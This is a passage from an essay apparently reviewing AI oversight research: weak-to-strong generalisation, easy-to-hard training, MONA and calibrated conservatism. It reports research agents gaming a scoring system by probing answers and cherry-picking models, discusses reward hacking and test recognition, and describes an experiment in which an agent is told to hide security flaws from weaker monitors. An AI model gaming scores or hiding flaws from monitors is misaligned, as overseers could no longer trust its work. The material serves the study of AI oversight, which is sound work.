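The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. An agent could change its answer to a single test question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained many versions of a model and kept whichever happened to score best. On a programming task, the agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the ones they detected, but even without cheating, repeated scoring can fit a method to the test questions,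 so 0.97 probably overstates what the method would achieve elsewhere.

Tests on new material are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where it roughly doubled the human result. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the result improved by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the cause was their simple way of drawing out the model's preferences. So far, the agents have shown that much better methods exist for particular pairs of small models, but not that one method works on the models that developers release.

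### Easy questions with reliable answers

A developer can train a model only on tasks easy enough for people to label well, and hope that it also does well on hard tasks, where labels are unreliable. Anthropic suggests in its recommendations for research that this easy-to-hard generalisation might be especially useful when supervisors make systematic errors on hard tasks, because training then never rewards the model for copying those errors.

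Early results on generalising from easy to hard problems were promising. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Another study found that reward models could generalise from easy to hard problems even where the models writing the answers might not.

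Kordi and colleagues tested the idea with a finer measure of difficulty. They took six sets of test questions, each with results from more than 4,000 language models, and estimated every question's difficulty β and every model's ability θ from the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

Researchers divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up less accurate than before training. On a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth improved on the next few groups but did worse from the middle of the range upwards. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

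This is less discouraging for supervision than it looks, because these experiments defined easy questions as those that are easy for language models. That had little to do with school grade, question length or other human measures of difficulty. A supervisor would choose questions that people can label reliably, and many of those are hard for models. Training on them could therefore cover much of the range of difficulty for models. This may be one reason why the earlier studies, which mostly used human measures, had better results.

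The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used only ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on problems such as planning. All except ordinary fine-tuning improved performance on harder problems after training on easier ones, and reinforcement learning did best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the gain was close to zero or negative. A supervisor should therefore worry about hard cases that look different from the easy ones, not only those with more steps.

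Correct labels on easy questions also can't distinguish an honest model from the human simulator, because both answer them the same way. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, training on easy number comparisons didn't stop a probe from following a speaker's politics instead of the facts. Their study didn't include weak-to-strong methods, which might do better or worse.

### Testing where nobody can mark the answers

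Every result so far depends on someone knowing the right answers to the hard questions. When nobody does, the developer can't measure whether the model has generalised. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a basic obstacle to training agents for hard-to-supervise research. Suppose the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent could learn to predict the results very well even if the tests measure something other than honesty, such as how well a model recognises a test.

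One reply is to use tasks that experts can judge and novices can't. Novices supervise the model, and experts then check whether it has learned to do better than the novices' feedback. Recorded answers can take the place of experts. In the earlier experiment on predicting gender, people were right only 60% of the time, but the researchers had the true answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that its method reached 80% on this task without any labels, the same accuracy as training on the true answers.

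Bowkis and colleagues propose comparing agents with human teams on finished research projects. These projects could serve the same purpose, as long as they are too recent for the model to have read about. More finished projects would be available for testing older models, because their cut-off dates are earlier, but those models are less capable.

Such tests can rule out a method, but passing them supports only a limited conclusion. If a method generalises correctly on 20 out of 20 test tasks, its failure rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Every test task is also one that some expert could judge or that people eventually solved. Tasks that depend on cues no person understands may differ in ways that affect whether the method generalises correctly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest closing this gap with either a theory good enough to predict how models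 generalise or better ways to judge the hard task directly.

### Proofs that a computer can check

For some tasks, a person doesn't need to judge the work. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. The permanent is a number calculated from a square table of numbers, and the proofs establish that no polynomial in the table's size limits how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute it. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

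Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. It doesn't matter whether the model found the idea through careful reasoning, a lucky guess or patterns that nobody can describe. Ramanujan's colleagues would not have needed his track record if each of his claims had come with such a proof. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people mean by VP ≠ VNP, since Lean would also accept a valid proof of some other statement. Reading the statement and its definitions is much less work than following the whole proof.

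Few tasks have a check this strong. A computer can verify that a program meets a written specification, but the specification may omit the requirement to keep customers' data private. Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. A doctor can compare a diagnosis with what later happens to the patient, but the answer comes late, and the treatment may have changed the outcome. Other tasks have no test to run or outcome to wait for. Deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, or which research to fund, requires judgement, and experts disagree.

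A numerical score is also weaker evidence than a proof. The agents working on weak-to-strong generalisation had an exact score to aim for, and they raised it in ways that had nothing to do with supervision.

Some people expect that training models on more tasks that people can check will also make them good at tasks that nobody can check, and point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers have been able to train models on it directly. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. I think the reply is right about writing, but it doesn't settle whether such generalisation occurs. Finding out would require the tests with experts or completed research.

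### Rewarding steps the supervisor can foresee

If a reward is partly wrong and nobody can correct it, a developer can limit how effectively a model learns to exploit it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", does this for tasks with several steps. Training is myopic because it doesn't reinforce a step for rewards that arrive later. The supervisor looks ahead instead, rating each step by how useful she expects it to be.

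In an invented example, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The supervisor approves the program if it passes the tests.

| Tests the agent writes first | Supervisor's forecast | Approval at the end | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Trivial tests that almost any program passes | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Unfamiliar tests that find more faults | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

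Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the approval that comes at the end, so it favours the trivial tests. MONA uses the supervisor's forecast instead, so it favours the thorough ones. The agent doesn't choose the unfamiliar tests, which would have been better still, because the supervisor doesn't see their value in advance. The loss is 0.2 here, and it would be larger on tasks where the best steps look strange to people. This is a version of the choice Christiano described about the particle accelerator.

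The method protects against this by giving an early step no credit for setting up a later trick unless the supervisor also approves of that step. *MONA* applies the idea to writing tests before code, reviewing loan applications and a simple grid world, and concludes that it can reduce reward hacking that takes several steps.

This approach doesn't protect against a flaw that fits into one step. If a single answer contains a false claim that the supervisor can't recognise, she will approve the answer and training will reinforce it. The supervisor also has to forecast without copying the eventual result. If the developer adjusted her forecasts until they matched the approval at the end, the trivial tests would again receive the highest reward.

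### Adjusting caution to the harm observed

A developer can also restrict an agent after training. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score every action, and the penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the default. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

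U − λΔ,

where λ determines how much the penalty counts. After every action, the system observes the harm ℓ, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and changes λ to

λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the rate of harm the developer will accept, and η scales each adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one. If more than one action in twenty were harmful, λ would keep rising until the system chose the safe default every time.

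Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average harm is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is the level at which the system always chooses the default. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, the second term is 11/n, which falls to one percentage point after 1,100 actions. The guarantee holds even if someone deliberately presents the agent with the most difficult situations.

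They tested this on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a low-effort, a medium-effort and a high-effort solution to each. For about half the problems, it was instructed to hide a security flaw in the high-effort solution. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution, and each copy had only four other files from the project for comparison. The low-effort solution was the safe default.

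| Setting | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort solution | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Accepted rate of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Accepted rate of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Accepted rate of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the high-effort solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed solutions stayed close to or below the accepted rate, but at an accepted rate of 5%, the agent solved only half as many problems as it did without limits. The control over harm came mainly from seeing which solutions had turned out to be flawed, and much less from the reviewers' ability to spot the flaws. A system that ignored the reviewers and picked the high-effort solution at random one time in eleven would also have a 5% rate of flaws and would solve about 13.5% of the problems.

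The loss of reward was smaller in a text-based adventure game, where the agent broke ethical rules in 21.5% of its moves without limits. With an accepted rate of 15%, it broke them in 12.7% of moves and earned about the same reward. With an accepted rate of 5%, it broke them in 6.2% of moves, but its reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5.

The guarantee depends on reports of harm reaching the system. Overman and Bayati show that it still holds when those reports contain random errors or arrive late, as when a user discovers a security flaw a month later. It does not cover flaws that stay hidden. If people only ever discover half of the harmful actions, a recorded rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. If they discover none, λ keeps falling and the penalty disappears. The guarantee also requires overseers to give a harmful action a different score from the default, because otherwise its penalty is zero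 and no value of λ will exclude it.

The method also needs a safe default. Doing nothing is safe when a software patch can wait, but not when a patient needs treatment. Even with a safe default, the guarantee applies to an average over many actions. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because the first harmful action may leave no chance to raise λ, and they recommend monitoring individual actions as well.
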